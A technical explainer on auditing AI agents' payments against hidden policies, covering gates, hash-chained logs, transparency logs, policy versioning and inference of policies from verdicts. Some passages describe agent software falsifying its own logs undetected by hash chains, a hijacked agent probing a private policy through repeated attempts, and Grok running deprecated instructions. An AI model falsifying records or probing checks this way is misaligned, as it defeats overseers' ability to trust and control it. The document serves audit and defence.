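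A single noncompliant payment would disprove the claim that every payment complied. To support the claim, the insurer needs independent records that would have revealed any such payment.

### Gates that refuse actions without a proof

A gate prevents omissions by blocking any action that lacks a valid proof. The guard in ERC-8354 is a gate for money held in the firm's contract, but it does not cover money in the firm's ordinary bank account.

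The gate must also carry out the same action it checked, as ERC-8354 requires. If a gate only sends "allow" to a separate payment program, outsiders also need evidence of what that program did. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest an attestation or a verifiable receipt.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a gate that saves every decision to a hash-chained log before it answers. If it can't save one, it returns an error. Shaw ran it 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, and sent 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the log. On a laptop, the gate handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer, more than enough for a purchasing firm.

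Whether every action was checked also depends on the client's settings. By default, the client in Shaw's system lets an action go ahead when the gate doesn't answer, and records that it did so. To block the action instead, the firm has to choose a stricter setting. The log lists decisions, not payments, so it can also include decisions about actions that never happened. For example, 287 requests left a decision in the log but got no answer.

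### Numbered actions and chained logs

If a gate numbers actions consecutively, an insurer who holds proofs 1 to 40 and 42 knows to ask for number 41. But if the firm withholds the last proof, the insurer won't notice unless it learns the latest number from somewhere else. Numbering also doesn't reveal a payment that bypassed the gate, because that payment never got a number.

Fatonie and colleagues require each agent's action numbers to increase, but not necessarily by one, so a jump from 40 to 42 would be valid under the standard. Their example contract adds one each time, and an outsider should check that the firm's contract does the same.

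In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated lost records to test how well the true number of actions can be estimated from gaps in the numbering. When the system lost records independently of one another, the method's 95% interval contained the true number in about 94% of trials. The interval contained the true number in one trial out of 500 when 5% of actions bypassed the gate, and in no trials when records disappeared in blocks of 12.

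A hash chain reveals later edits to an entry, but a chain that has lost its newest entries still passes the check. In a comparison test, Shaw set the database to confirm decisions before saving them to disk. Crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed the check. An outsider who regularly receives the latest hash can detect such a loss, because the shortened chain will no longer contain that hash, but still can't detect that the firm never wrote an entry.

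A hash chain also does not show that its entries are true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs an AI agent falsify its own log in 28 runs. The software left out a reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in the other 14. The hash chain passed the check every time.

### Comparing the log with someone else's records

The better test is to compare the log with a record that the firm doesn't write. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues kept a second record of the messages between the agent's software and its language model. They checked each record against the other to find entries that were missing from the log or invented. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

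It also found an accidental fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent had left out some of the model's requested actions, though the logs looked complete.

The second record must be outside the firm's control, or the firm could falsify both records. Dai and colleagues found that the model provider's stored copy of each call matched their second record exactly, so a provider could supply this evidence. For payments, the natural second record is the bank statement. The bank could give the insurer a signed commitment for each payment instead of the amount. The insurer could then match payments to proofs one by one.

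A mismatch between records can have several causes. In another part of Zhao's example, the mail system shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao treats that email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

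If every available record is incomplete, statistics can still estimate how much is missing. Suppose an agent's log contains 80 actions, a check of the files and databases it changed finds 60, and 48 appear in both. The log therefore caught 48 of the 60 actions that the check found, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all actions, the total is

80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100.

The two records together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both. In Theodoro's test with real software failures, a 95% interval around such an estimate contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records. Counting those as misses would bring the success rate just below the 90% target.

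This estimate can reveal unreliable software but probably not a dishonest firm. It assumes that an action missing from one record is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. A firm hiding a payment would try to remove it from both. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final check. The interval then contained the true value in only 19% of trials, and the error could not be detected from the result.

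### Two payments of $70,000

A firm can also break a rule even when every fact is true and every payment has a proof. Suppose the supplier splits a $140,000 order into two $70,000 invoices, and the agent pays both before noon without sign-off. Version 1 of the firm's policy allows each payment, and each is below the $100,000 legal limit. But if the legal rule applies that limit to the total paid for an order, the firm needed sign-off.

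Two separate proofs can't reveal this, because neither contains the total. In ERC-8366, each registered policy authorises a single payment. junbeomlee leaves budgets that cover several payments to a later standard, because they need a running total, which ERC-8366's proof check can't store.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) describes systems that enforce such limits with running counters or commitments. Beer, Zingg and colleagues (2024), in *PayOff*, use this approach in a design for a digital euro that limits how much money each person can hold. The purchasing firm could adapt it to limit spending on an order. After payment number i, it would commit to

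Kᵢ = Commit(k, Tᵢ, i, Kᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where k is a secret key that stays the same, Tᵢ is the total so far and rᵢ is a random number. With each payment vᵢ, the firm would prove that:

1. A registry has signed the previous commitment, Kᵢ₋₁.
2. The new total is Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ, and the payment count has gone up by one.
3. The new total is at most $100,000, or a person has signed off.
4. The serial number published with the payment equals F(k, i), where F is a pseudorandom function.

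The total starts at zero, and the first payment raises it to $70,000. The second would raise it to $140,000, so the firm can't make the proof without a sign-off. The totals stay hidden.

The firm might try to reuse the original commitment, with its total of zero, to make a second proof for $70,000. Both payments would then have the serial number F(k, 1), so the registry would refuse to sign the second commitment. In Beer and colleagues' system, people can pay each other offline, so the central bank may discover a repeated number only afterwards. Each payment also carries a tag, and the tags on two payments with the same serial number reveal who cheated. The payer's part of the calculation takes about 0.3 seconds.

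The firm could also register twice and keep two totals. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a review of digital payment systems, points out that limits on individual users require central registration and a way to stop people from creating several identities. A registry of companies would also have to recognise subsidiaries. A simpler way for the firm to avoid the rule would be to give the invoices different order numbers, which would again be false input. A rule that adds up all payments to a supplier within 30 days would be harder to evade, but each commitment would then have to include the dates and amounts of recent payments.

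If the firm makes one of the payments from another bank account, without a proof, the running total will be too low. Beer and colleagues face a similar problem with users who leave out payments when they report to the central bank. Their system can detect this if the user keeps making payments with honest people, but not in every case.

### What a supplier can check and what takes a regulator

The supplier in this example knows it received $140,000, but it may have split the invoice itself, and it has no reason to object to being paid. Someone who can see the firm's other payments therefore has to enforce the legal rule.

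| Remedy | What a supplier can do | What a regulator can add |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from the source | Check it, if the firm supplies it | Require the bank to provide one |
| Gate | Read a public contract's code and check that its own payment went through the gate | Require the firm to send all its payments through the gate |
| Numbering and chained log | Keep the latest hash it has seen | Demand missing entries |
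| Comparison with other records | Compare the log with its own receipts | Get statements for all the firm's accounts |
| Running total | Check the proof and the registry's signature | Require one registration per firm and group related companies |

An insurer can get some of the same powers by contract, for example by making cover depend on access to bank statements. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. If a vendor advertises tamper-proof logs, the buyer should ask which record the agent does not write.

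Regulators can't rely on the EU's AI Act to establish whether the facts are true and every action was checked because, as Zhao points out, the Act's logging duty doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

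## Proving which version of the policy was in force

A proof can rest on the wrong version of the policy even when the facts are true and no payment is missing. The purchasing firm switched to version 2, with its $60,000 limit, at noon. Suppose its policy engine still uses version 1 for the $70,000 payment at 12:30 and produces a valid proof that version 1 allows it. "Version 1 was active" can then mean four things, only two of which are true.

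| Claim about version 1 | At 12:30 | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The text existed by then | True | A timestamp from someone other than the firm |
| The firm used it for this payment | True | The version's commitment inside the proof |
| It was the only current version | False | A complete record of versions that looks the same to everyone |
| It was the version the firm had to use | False | The decision, contract or law that set the date of the change |

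A compliance proof supports only the claim that the firm used version 1. Even a perfect record of versions may not show which version the firm had to use. Suppose the firm's insurer required version 2's $60,000 limit from noon, but an employee didn't register version 2 until 12:20. At 12:10 the record would correctly list version 1 as the only current version, although the firm already had to apply version 2.

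Inside one company, a signed rule registry like Gopalakrishna's can provide evidence that an agent used the required version of a rule, because the gateway specifies that version in each request and the agent can't pick an older one. But a signature on an old rule stays valid after the team replaces the rule, so the team should also sign the date each version takes effect.

### Timestamps against backdating

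A firm could write a lenient policy today and put last year's date on it. To rule that out, it can send the policy's commitment to a time-stamping authority, which signs the commitment together with the time on its own clock. The authority never sees the policy. *CPP Core* (2026), an individual's IETF draft about proving when a camera took a picture, requires such an independent timestamp because a device's own record of the time is only a claim by its owner.

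A timestamp shows that the text existed by a certain time, but not that the firm ever used it. The firm could timestamp ten policies in January, with limits from $10,000 to $100,000, and in June present whichever one suited the payment in question.

In the forum discussion that Fatonie and colleagues opened for ERC-8354, a developer tested recording 32 random bytes on a public blockchain, which accepted them just as it would have accepted the hash of a real document. The developer's verification service, which keeps a separate record of genuine evidence, rejected the bytes both before and after they were recorded. An outsider who treated any dated hash as evidence of a policy would have mistaken the random bytes for such evidence.

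### Public logs

If the firm has to enter every version in one public log, it can't keep ten dated policies in reserve without anyone noticing. The best-known example of such logging is Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to identify websites, and an authority that issues them might give an impostor one for somebody else's site. In this system, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where a site's owner can look for any they didn't request.

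*RFC 9943*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the idea to signed statements about any product, mainly software. Its architecture is called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). To use it for a policy, the firm would sign a statement containing the commitment to version 2 and submit it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt that outsiders can check without contacting the service.

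The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the architecture as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, but other parts are unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, editors are preparing the programming interface for publication, and the IETF's steering group has one receipt format on its agenda for 17 December 2026. The page also lists 39 related documents, many of them proposals by individuals for recording what AI agents do. Being listed doesn't mean a proposal is endorsed, and one, on agent payments, now contains only a two-page notice that it has been discontinued.

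A receipt contains an inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the log has eight entries and the last is the commitment to version 2. Let a be the combined hash of entries 1 to 4, b the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, c the hash of entry 7 and d the hash of entry 8. The service signs a single value, the head of the log:

head = H(a, H(b, H(c, d))).

The inclusion proof for version 2 consists of a, b and c. The supplier computes d from the entry, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed head. Three hashes are enough for eight entries, and about 20 for a million.

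A consistency proof shows that the service has only added entries since an earlier time. Suppose the supplier saved the head when the log had four entries, so the saved value is a. The service now sends e, the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and the supplier checks that

H(a, e) = head.

If anyone had changed, removed or reordered the first four entries, the check against the saved value would fail. SCITT receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional, so the supplier should ask for a service that offers both.

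These proofs protect the log against later changes, but the entries can still be misleading. Another developer in the discussion with Fatonie and colleagues explained that a dishonest issuer can add well-formed entries that it shouldn't. For example, the firm could restore the $80,000 limit as version 3 at 12:29, pay the supplier, and return to $60,000 as version 4 at 12:31. The log would preserve all of this, but an outsider who sees only commitments would learn that the firm changed its policy twice in two minutes, not why. An auditor who could open the commitments would see that the firm had raised the limit just long enough to pay the supplier.

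Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements or leave statements out. They advise outsiders to reject any statement that has no receipt from a service the outsiders trust. They also warn that entries may not appear in the order their issuers signed them. The log's date for version 2 is the time of registration, but the firm may have meant the new limit to apply earlier or later.

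### Showing different versions to different people

A dishonest log operator could show the supplier a log in which version 1 is the latest entry and the insurer a log in which version 2 is. Each log could pass every inclusion and consistency check, because neither party sees the other's log.

The supplier and the insurer can catch the service showing them different histories by comparing the signed heads they received. If the service signed two different heads for a log of eight entries, the two signatures together prove that it gave out conflicting histories. If the supplier's head covers seven entries and the insurer's covers eight, they should ask the service for a consistency proof linking the two heads. If the service can supply one, the supplier's copy was only out of date. Otherwise the histories conflict.

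An out-of-date copy can do as much harm as a false one, since a supplier who never receives the eighth entry will still believe that version 1 is current. Outsiders therefore need a head that is recent and dated as well as consistent.

The comparison also requires the observers to be in touch. The firm's suppliers may not know each other, so the insurer or a trade association would probably have to collect the heads. Birkholz and colleagues call conflicting views "equivocation" and design the signatures so they can serve as evidence against the service, but leave liability to each industry that uses the system.

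A public blockchain largely removes the need for such comparisons, because everyone who reads it sees the same record. The firm could still register two policies under two names, each with only one current version, and apply the more lenient policy to favoured suppliers. A contract should therefore specify the log and the name under which the firm registers its policy, so that a proof about any other policy doesn't count.

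### The version registry in ERC-8354

ERC-8354 keeps its record of versions on a blockchain. Each version has its own entry, consisting of a key and a value:

key = H(organisation, version number)

value = the commitment to that version's text.

When the firm registers version 2 at noon, the registry adds a second entry and keeps the first. This changes the policy root, which fixes all the entries, from R1 to R2, and the registry publishes an event with the new root, the version number and the time. Fatonie and colleagues forbid overwriting because an auditor who examines an old decision needs the entry for the policy version it was made under. If the firm overwrote that entry, its old proofs would remain valid, and nobody could tell from them that the audit trail was gone.

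The ban on updating or removing entries depends on the program that writes the firm's entries. The underlying registry, specified in Ethereum's ERC-7812, has functions for both, so a carelessly or dishonestly written program could use them. Outsiders can read the program's code to check that it doesn't. The registry also keeps a timestamped history of roots, which gives every version of the policy an independent date.

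### The hour after noon

The guard, the program that checks proofs before releasing money, accepts proofs made against the current root. It also accepts proofs made against an older root for a grace period after the firm replaces that root. The firm chooses the length of this period, and the standard's tests use one hour.

At 12:30 the guard receives a proof that version 1, recorded under R1, allows the $70,000 payment. The firm replaced R1 only 30 minutes earlier, so the guard still accepts it. If the other checks succeed, the supplier receives the $70,000, even though the firm's limit has been $60,000 since noon. From 13:00 the guard rejects R1.

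The engine could have made the proof after noon. One of the standard's tests creates a verdict after the root has changed twice, gives it a new expiry time and points it at the oldest root, and the guard accepts it. A verdict contains an expiry time but no creation time, so nobody can tell from it whether the firm had a proof waiting in the queue at noon or deliberately went back to the old limit at 12:29.

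The grace period exists because a firm may use several blockchains. The firm registers its policy on one, and the others receive copies of the root after a delay. If the guards accepted only the newest root, they might refuse every payment until the copies were updated. Fatonie and colleagues advise organisations to publish the grace period and treat it as a promise about how quickly they can withdraw a permission. Organisations whose agents may be hostile should keep the period shorter than the time the slowest blockchain takes to add a block, and accept that some legitimate payments will fail.

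The one-hour grace period can prolong the effect of a mistake. Suppose somebody types a limit of $600,000 at noon and corrects it at 12:01. The code on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site counts the grace period separately for each root, from the moment that root stopped being current, so the guard would accept proofs under the mistaken limit until 13:01. The firm's agent could also choose the most lenient version from the past hour. The code stores only eight replaced roots, so if a firm changes its policy more than eight times within an hour, the oldest roots lapse early, which errs on the side of refusing payments.

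Fatonie and colleagues intend the grace period to limit how long an old version remains usable, but the draft's wording appears to leave a way around it. The registry never overwrites entries, so those under R2 include both versions 1 and 2. The proof must show that the policy is registered under the root with some version number, but that number is private, and no required check ensures it is the latest. At 15:00 the firm could therefore prove that version 1, as recorded under the current root, allows the $70,000 payment, and the guard would have no basis for rejecting it.

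The standard could close this gap by making the version number public in each verdict and having the guard compare it with the registry's current number. To allow for the grace period, the guard would also accept any number the firm had replaced within the past hour. This change would reveal little, since the registry already announces each new version number.

### Emergency revocation

If the firm discovers at 12:15 that criminals are exploiting the old limit, it can revoke its registration. The guard then rejects every root, with no grace period. This also stops payments that version 2 allows, because the firm can't revoke a single version or rule. Payments that have already gone through stay valid.

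Revocation is permanent in the published code, but Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge in the forum discussion that the standard doesn't forbid an organisation from reactivating a revoked registration. An outsider who wants revocation to be final has to check the particular registry's code.

### Replacing the interpreter

The meaning of version 2 can change even if its text stays the same. Suppose the firm replaces a policy interpreter that compares the limit with the amount including tax with one that uses the amount before tax. An invoice for $66,000 including 10% tax is $60,000 before tax. Under version 2, the old interpreter rejects it and the new one allows it. The policy's commitment, version number and root don't change.

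The interpreter's verification key does change, and the registry publishes an event containing the old and new keys. Fatonie and colleagues point out that someone watching the registry will therefore notice the replacement, but that the event doesn't show what is different. A supplier who looks only at version numbers would miss the replacement.

There is no grace period for old interpreters. The guard checks each proof against the current key, so the firm's unused proofs from the old interpreter stop working at once. This is stricter than the rule for old policies, and it means a planned replacement will interrupt some payments.

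Outsiders should also watch which program the guard uses to check proofs. If a registry lets the firm change that program, the firm could substitute one that accepts any proof. The draft requires an event when the firm first names the program but doesn't define one for later changes.

### Version numbers that a provider asserts

Many commercial systems identify a policy by a number instead of a commitment. In Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a customer saves a finished policy as a numbered version that can no longer change. The live system then refers to the policy by an identifier ending in that number, such as ":1" (Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Prove It, Part 3*).

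Numbered versions are good practice inside a company because they let engineers edit a draft without changing the live policy. But nobody can compute the number from the policy's text, so an outside supplier who receives a file labelled "version 1" has to trust that Amazon kept that version unchanged and that the firm sent the right file. Amazon's records are still better evidence than the firm's own, because Amazon has less reason to lie about the firm's payments.

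Chunawala and colleagues also recommend keeping a log of every check as evidence for regulators. Their sample log entry records the time, the question, the answer and the solver's findings, but it has no separate field for the policy version. The time comes from the customer's own computer. A firm that copies the sample should add the version's identifier and a hash of the policy text, and have someone else timestamp the entries.

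They say that once a customer updates and regenerates a policy, every AI system that uses it immediately complies with the new rules. But according to their own instructions, a live system that refers to version 1 will keep using version 1 until somebody points it at version 2. The purchasing firm could save its new limit at noon, forget to switch the system to version 2, and apply the old limit for weeks.

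The developer of an AI review service, who took part in the ERC-8354 discussion, replaced the service's plain version label with a hash that outsiders can compute from the label, the published review rules and the exact edition of a public test suite. The developer downloaded the published rules, recomputed the hash and got the same value the live service had returned. The hash ties the version to a particular text, but it doesn't show that the language model behind the service followed that text, and the developer doesn't claim otherwise.

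### Grok's outdated instructions

Outdated rules have come back into use in at least one well-known AI system. xAI gives its chatbot, Grok, standing instructions called a system prompt. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt, and Grok began making statements about violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and that Grok's system prompts later appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

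Less than two months later, an update on 7 July put "a set of deprecated instructions" back into use in Grok, according to an xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. According to The Decoder, the old instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements and led it to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.

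In terms of the four claims, the old instructions existed and Grok used them, but by xAI's account they were not the ones it should have used. The public had to take that account on trust, because nothing connected the prompt published on GitHub to the system answering users. An attestation that included a hash of the prompt could have connected the two.

xAI published its next prompt changes as well. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to the GitHub record of one of them. Such a record lets readers see how the published text changed from one date to the next, but xAI decides what goes into it. Willison also examined text that Grok 4 Heavy, another version of the model, had produced as its own system prompt. He couldn't tell whether it was genuine or whether the model had searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

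### Auditing the payment years later

Suppose an auditor examines the 12:30 payment in 2031. She has the right to see the old policy, but that right is useful only if the firm has kept the policy and any random number used in the commitment. The policy can't be recovered from the commitment. The 2026 proof will remain valid even if the firm deletes the policy, so a contract should say how long the firm must keep each version and preferably require someone else to hold a second copy.

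The auditor also needs the old interpreter's source code, the tools that compiled it into a working program, and the key for checking its proofs. The registry's current entry contains only the newest key, so she has to find the old one in the events. Developers in the ERC-8354 discussion recommend recompiling published source code and comparing the result, byte for byte, with the program in use. She can do the same for the interpreter if the firm has kept the exact tools.

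A policy is harder to audit when a language model applies it, because the provider may have retired the model by 2031. The review service in the ERC-8354 discussion publishes a hash of its model's name with each verdict. An auditor could tell from the hash that the service had switched models, but couldn't rerun the old one.

Individual payment records should identify the policy by its hash. *Cedulon* (2026), another individual's draft submitted to the IETF, describes a signed receipt for payments by AI agents. The receipt contains the payer, payee, amount, policy hash, time, outcome and a hash of the previous receipt. The issuer can register the receipt with a SCITT service, which dates it independently of the issuer's clock.

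Finally, the auditor needs the log of versions. The published ERC-8354 code keeps only eight replaced roots in its current records, so the auditor has to get older ones from past events or the underlying registry's history. Past events may be hard to obtain, because computers on the Ethereum network can discard old history. The draft also doesn't require an event when a firm changes its grace period. Unless somebody recorded the period at the time, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the guard should have accepted version 1 at 12:30.

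SCITT has a stricter rule for its own policies. A transparency service must decide whether to accept a statement under the latest acceptance rules in its log, without a grace period, and must keep enough information for auditors to repeat the decision. But if someone steals the key that signs its receipts, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft. A firm that wants its evidence to last should therefore register each version of its policy with two independent services and keep both receipts.

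With these records, the auditor can open version 1, run the old interpreter and confirm that an $80,000 limit allowed the payment. She can also see that version 2 became current at noon and that the guard accepted version 1 until 13:00. To decide whether the firm broke its own policy, she still needs to know whether it had agreed to honour payments approved before noon, and when its engine approved this one. Only the firm's internal records are likely to contain those facts.

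## What outsiders can infer about a hidden policy from its verdicts

Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof shows the verifier that its statement is true. If the statement is "the hidden policy allows this payment", the verifier learns something about the policy. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes policy checks between AI agents that are designed to reveal nothing "beyond the boolean decision itself". An outsider can learn little from one decision but may be able to collect many.

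### Finding the limit in 17 tries

Suppose a supplier can quote the purchasing firm's agent any whole-dollar price from $0 to $100,000 and learn each time whether the agent may pay without sign-off. The supplier knows that the policy is a single limit, but not that the limit is $60,000. Its best approach is to quote the middle of the remaining range each time.

| Try | Quote | Verdict | Range left for the limit |
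|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Allow | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| 2 | $75,000 | Deny | $50,000 to $74,999 |
| 3 | $62,500 | Deny | $50,000 to $62,499 |
| 4 | $56,250 | Allow | $56,250 to $62,499 |
| 5 | $59,375 | Allow | $59,375 to $62,499 |

There are 100,001 possible limits at the start, and each try roughly halves the number. Since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, the supplier needs at most 17 tries to find the exact limit. After five, it knows the limit to within about $3,100, which is close enough to price its next offer. If it assumes the firm chose a multiple of $1,000, it needs only two more tries to find the limit.

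The supplier can make these inferences without a proof, because it can see whether the money arrives. A firm with a secret limit therefore reveals the same information even if it uses no cryptography. Proofs make the inference more reliable, because a proved refusal always comes from the registered policy, while a payment can be missing for other reasons, such as a clerk's absence.

An attacker who takes over the agent can probe the hidden policy much faster than a supplier can. Under ERC-8354 the agent never holds the rules, but it can propose payments and see which ones the policy engine allows. In the forum discussion with Fatonie and colleagues, a developer warned that if refused attempts leave no record, the agent can keep changing a transaction until it passes, "effectively probing the private policy for free".

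### Unseen refusals and limited tries

A bystander learns less than the supplier because refused payments never reach the blockchain in ERC-8354, although Fatonie and colleagues describe this as a side effect, not a guarantee. If the largest payment the agent made alone was $58,500, the bystander knows that the limit is at least that high but can't prove an upper bound. A long run of payments just below $60,000, with none above, would still strongly suggest a limit near $60,000.

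The supplier's search is also harder if an accepted quote commits it to a sale, because it then has to start high and work down. Starting at $100,000 and dropping by $1,000 each time, it would reach $60,000 on the 41st quote. This is slower than halving the range with each quote, but the supplier sells at the highest price the agent may pay, which the firm wanted to prevent.

If the firm allows the supplier only q tries, halving the range each time leaves about 100,001 ÷ 2^q possible limits, or about 12,500 after three tries. But if the firm allows three tries a month and doesn't change the limit, the supplier can make the 17 tries needed to find it within six months.

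### Policies with more conditions

If the firm sets a separate limit for each of ten kinds of goods, the supplier needs ten searches, with up to 170 tries in all. The work grows in a similar way when a rule combines several facts in a weighted sum. *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (2016) proves that some rules with d facts take any learner as many tries as d separate halving searches. Doubling the number of facts therefore roughly doubles the work, which is modest protection.

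In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues measured how many questions it takes to copy a hidden model from its answers. For weighted sums, they used Lowd and Meek's method, which works like the supplier's search. It starts with a case that passes and a case that fails, and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find the border. Repeating this in different directions gives the weights.

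| Hidden rule | Average number of questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, yes or no | 827, with a different method | Over 99% agreement |
| Weighted sum, yes or no | 2,050 | Near-exact copy |
| Weighted sums that choose among several categories | 26,000 | Over 99.9% agreement |
| Neural network that chooses among several categories | 108,200 | 98% agreement on random inputs |

In each case, the researchers saw only the model's decision. The 2,050 questions come to about 50 for each number in the rule, and would have cost about 20 cents at the $0.0001 per answer that Amazon then charged.

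A hidden policy is easier to copy when its answers give more information. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries to make an exact copy of a credit-scoring decision tree with 26 leaves on BigML, a commercial service. BigML gave a confidence score with each answer and accepted queries with some inputs missing.

Rules with many interacting thresholds are harder to copy. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, compare the worst case to a chessboard, where an outsider has to ask about every square. A policy that divides each of three facts into ten bands has 1,000 combinations, and the outsider has to try them all if the verdict for one doesn't help predict the others. *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions* (2020) gives a similar result for rules that assign an unrelated value to each of n cases. With only yes-or-no answers, any learner's losses grow in proportion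 to n.

Outsiders can also learn from verdicts on cases they didn't choose. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out which new verdicts follow from a set of old ones when the rule is a weighted sum. Suppose the firm's rule combines the amount with the number of years it has dealt with the supplier. If the firm pays $40,000 to a supplier of two years' standing and refuses $50,000 to a supplier of one year's standing, it must also refuse $60,000 to a new supplier, whatever the weights, because the three cases lie on a straight line in that order.

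### Guessing the policy from its commitment

If the firm's commitment is a plain hash, an outsider who knows the policy's wording except for the limit may be able to find the limit without seeing any verdicts, by hashing the policy with each possible limit until the result matches the commitment. At 10,000 hashes a second, trying all 100,001 possible limits takes about ten seconds. The search runs on the outsider's computer, so the firm can't limit the number of guesses or detect them.

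A secret random number in the commitment stops this. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all for a single limit would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second.

Fatonie and colleagues make the random number optional for policies that are hard to guess, but even a long policy can be easy to guess. If a firm copies 40 pages from an industry template and changes one limit, an outsider with the template has only the same 100,001 possibilities to check. Including a random number with every policy is safer and adds negligible overhead.

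The firm also needs a new random number for each version. If it opens version 1 to an auditor and reuses the number for version 2, the auditor can find the new limit by guessing, without permission to see it. The random number does not protect against a supplier who learns about the limit from verdicts.

### Refusal categories, timing and public records

A supplier can learn more from the refusal categories in ERC-8354 than from a plain "deny". If the category means that the supplier is on a blocked list, as in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals code, the supplier knows that the firm has singled it out and that a lower price won't help. If the category means only that nothing permits the payment, a lower quote may succeed.

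Timing can reveal a verdict even when the firm pays. If the agent pays a $55,000 invoice in seconds and the firm pays a $70,000 invoice the next morning, the supplier can guess that the second needed a person's approval.

The time it takes to make a proof may also depend on the policy. An interpreter that stops at the first rule to settle the case will finish sooner when that rule is near the top. Fatonie and colleagues warn, in their list of unresolved issues, that an interpreter can be correct and still leak a policy's structure through its public outputs or errors. They are least confident about proving time, because nothing inside the proof controls it.

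Proof size can leak information in the same way. Gopalakrishna's range proofs are 64 bytes shorter for a 16-bit number than for a 32-bit one. If the firm always used the shortest proof that fits, a 16-bit proof would show that the hidden number is below 65,536. Using 32 bits for every proof avoids this. Some proof systems, such as the one in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, produce proofs of the same size for any calculation.

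Even a failure to produce a proof can reveal hidden information. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) examines proofs that a hidden AI model produced a given answer. Earlier systems proved a whole-number approximation of the model, which sometimes disagreed with the real one, so an honest provider could not always produce a proof. These failures depended on the model's hidden internal values. Song shows that if they occur at any rate above zero, someone who asks enough questions can use them to tell hidden values apart. Song therefore requires that the size, arrival time and failure of a proof not depend on secrets, and allows an honest provider at most about one failure per million answers.

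ERC-8354's public records also let a bystander sort an agent's payments by policy. The registry publishes the time of each policy change, and the guard publishes the agent and the policy root for each verdict it accepts. If the agent's largest payment was $79,500 before a change and $59,800 in the weeks after it, the bystander could reasonably conclude that the firm had cut its limit from about $80,000 to about $60,000. The date alone may also be revealing, since a change on the morning after a well-known fraud suggests that the old rules failed to stop it.

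### Defences and what they cost

The firm can send a supplier's quotes to a person after three refusals. This costs the firm little, but an honest supplier who mistyped a price has to wait. It works only if the supplier can't get a second identity, for example through a subsidiary, or share results with other suppliers.

Developers in the ERC-8354 discussion identified the same weakness in limits on agents. An agent that labels its own attempts can make each one look like the first, so someone else has to issue the identity that the limit applies to. The developers also considered single-use approvals from a person, each tied to one exact action. Fatonie's side pointed out that an agent could keep asking for new approvals, so probing would continue "at human speed instead of machine speed". The real safeguard would then be the person, who might tire of the requests.

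Batching reduces the number of verdicts: dvelton's AgentProof gives one for a whole session, and the purchasing firm could give one for a month's payments. Outsiders would learn much less, but they couldn't tell which payment broke the policy, and the verdict would come too late to stop it. A supplier who knows that every other payment in the batch is routine could still infer the verdict on its own. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since Gopalakrishna combined 16 range statements into one proof in about 173 milliseconds, though combining them makes the audit record less detailed.

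Padding makes different cases look alike. If the slowest proof takes three seconds, the firm can release every proof after three seconds, though this delays simple payments. Dummy checks can hide how often the agent uses a rule, but they take computing time and, on a public blockchain, incur fees. Gopalakrishna suggests padding and batching as defences but did not test them. To hide the dates of real changes, the firm could register a new commitment on the first of every month, with a new random number even if the text is the same. An urgent change would then have to wait until the next month or be registered early, which would reveal it.

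If proofs were published three months late, someone with no other way to learn the verdicts would need more than four years to get 17 answers one after another. A supplier that can see whether it has been paid would still learn the verdict without waiting for the proof, but it could no longer check the proof before shipping the goods.

The firm could add randomness near the limit, so that the agent pays some $61,000 invoices and refuses some at $59,000. Tramèr and colleagues suggest protecting a model's parameters by making similar rules hard to tell apart, but leave open how to do it. The drawback is that two suppliers with identical invoices could get different verdicts. The firm could use committed random numbers, like those Kroll and colleagues propose for tax audits, to prove that it didn't choose favourites.

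Finally, the firm can give its proofs only to a regulator. Other outsiders then learn nothing about the policy from the proofs, and a regulator with the power to read the policy gains little from studying verdicts. But the supplier then has no evidence of compliance.

### Why giving reasons discloses the policy

People who want a right to reasons are asking for the information these defences hide. If the firm explains that it refused a $70,000 invoice because its limit is $60,000, the supplier learns the limit in one try instead of up to 17.

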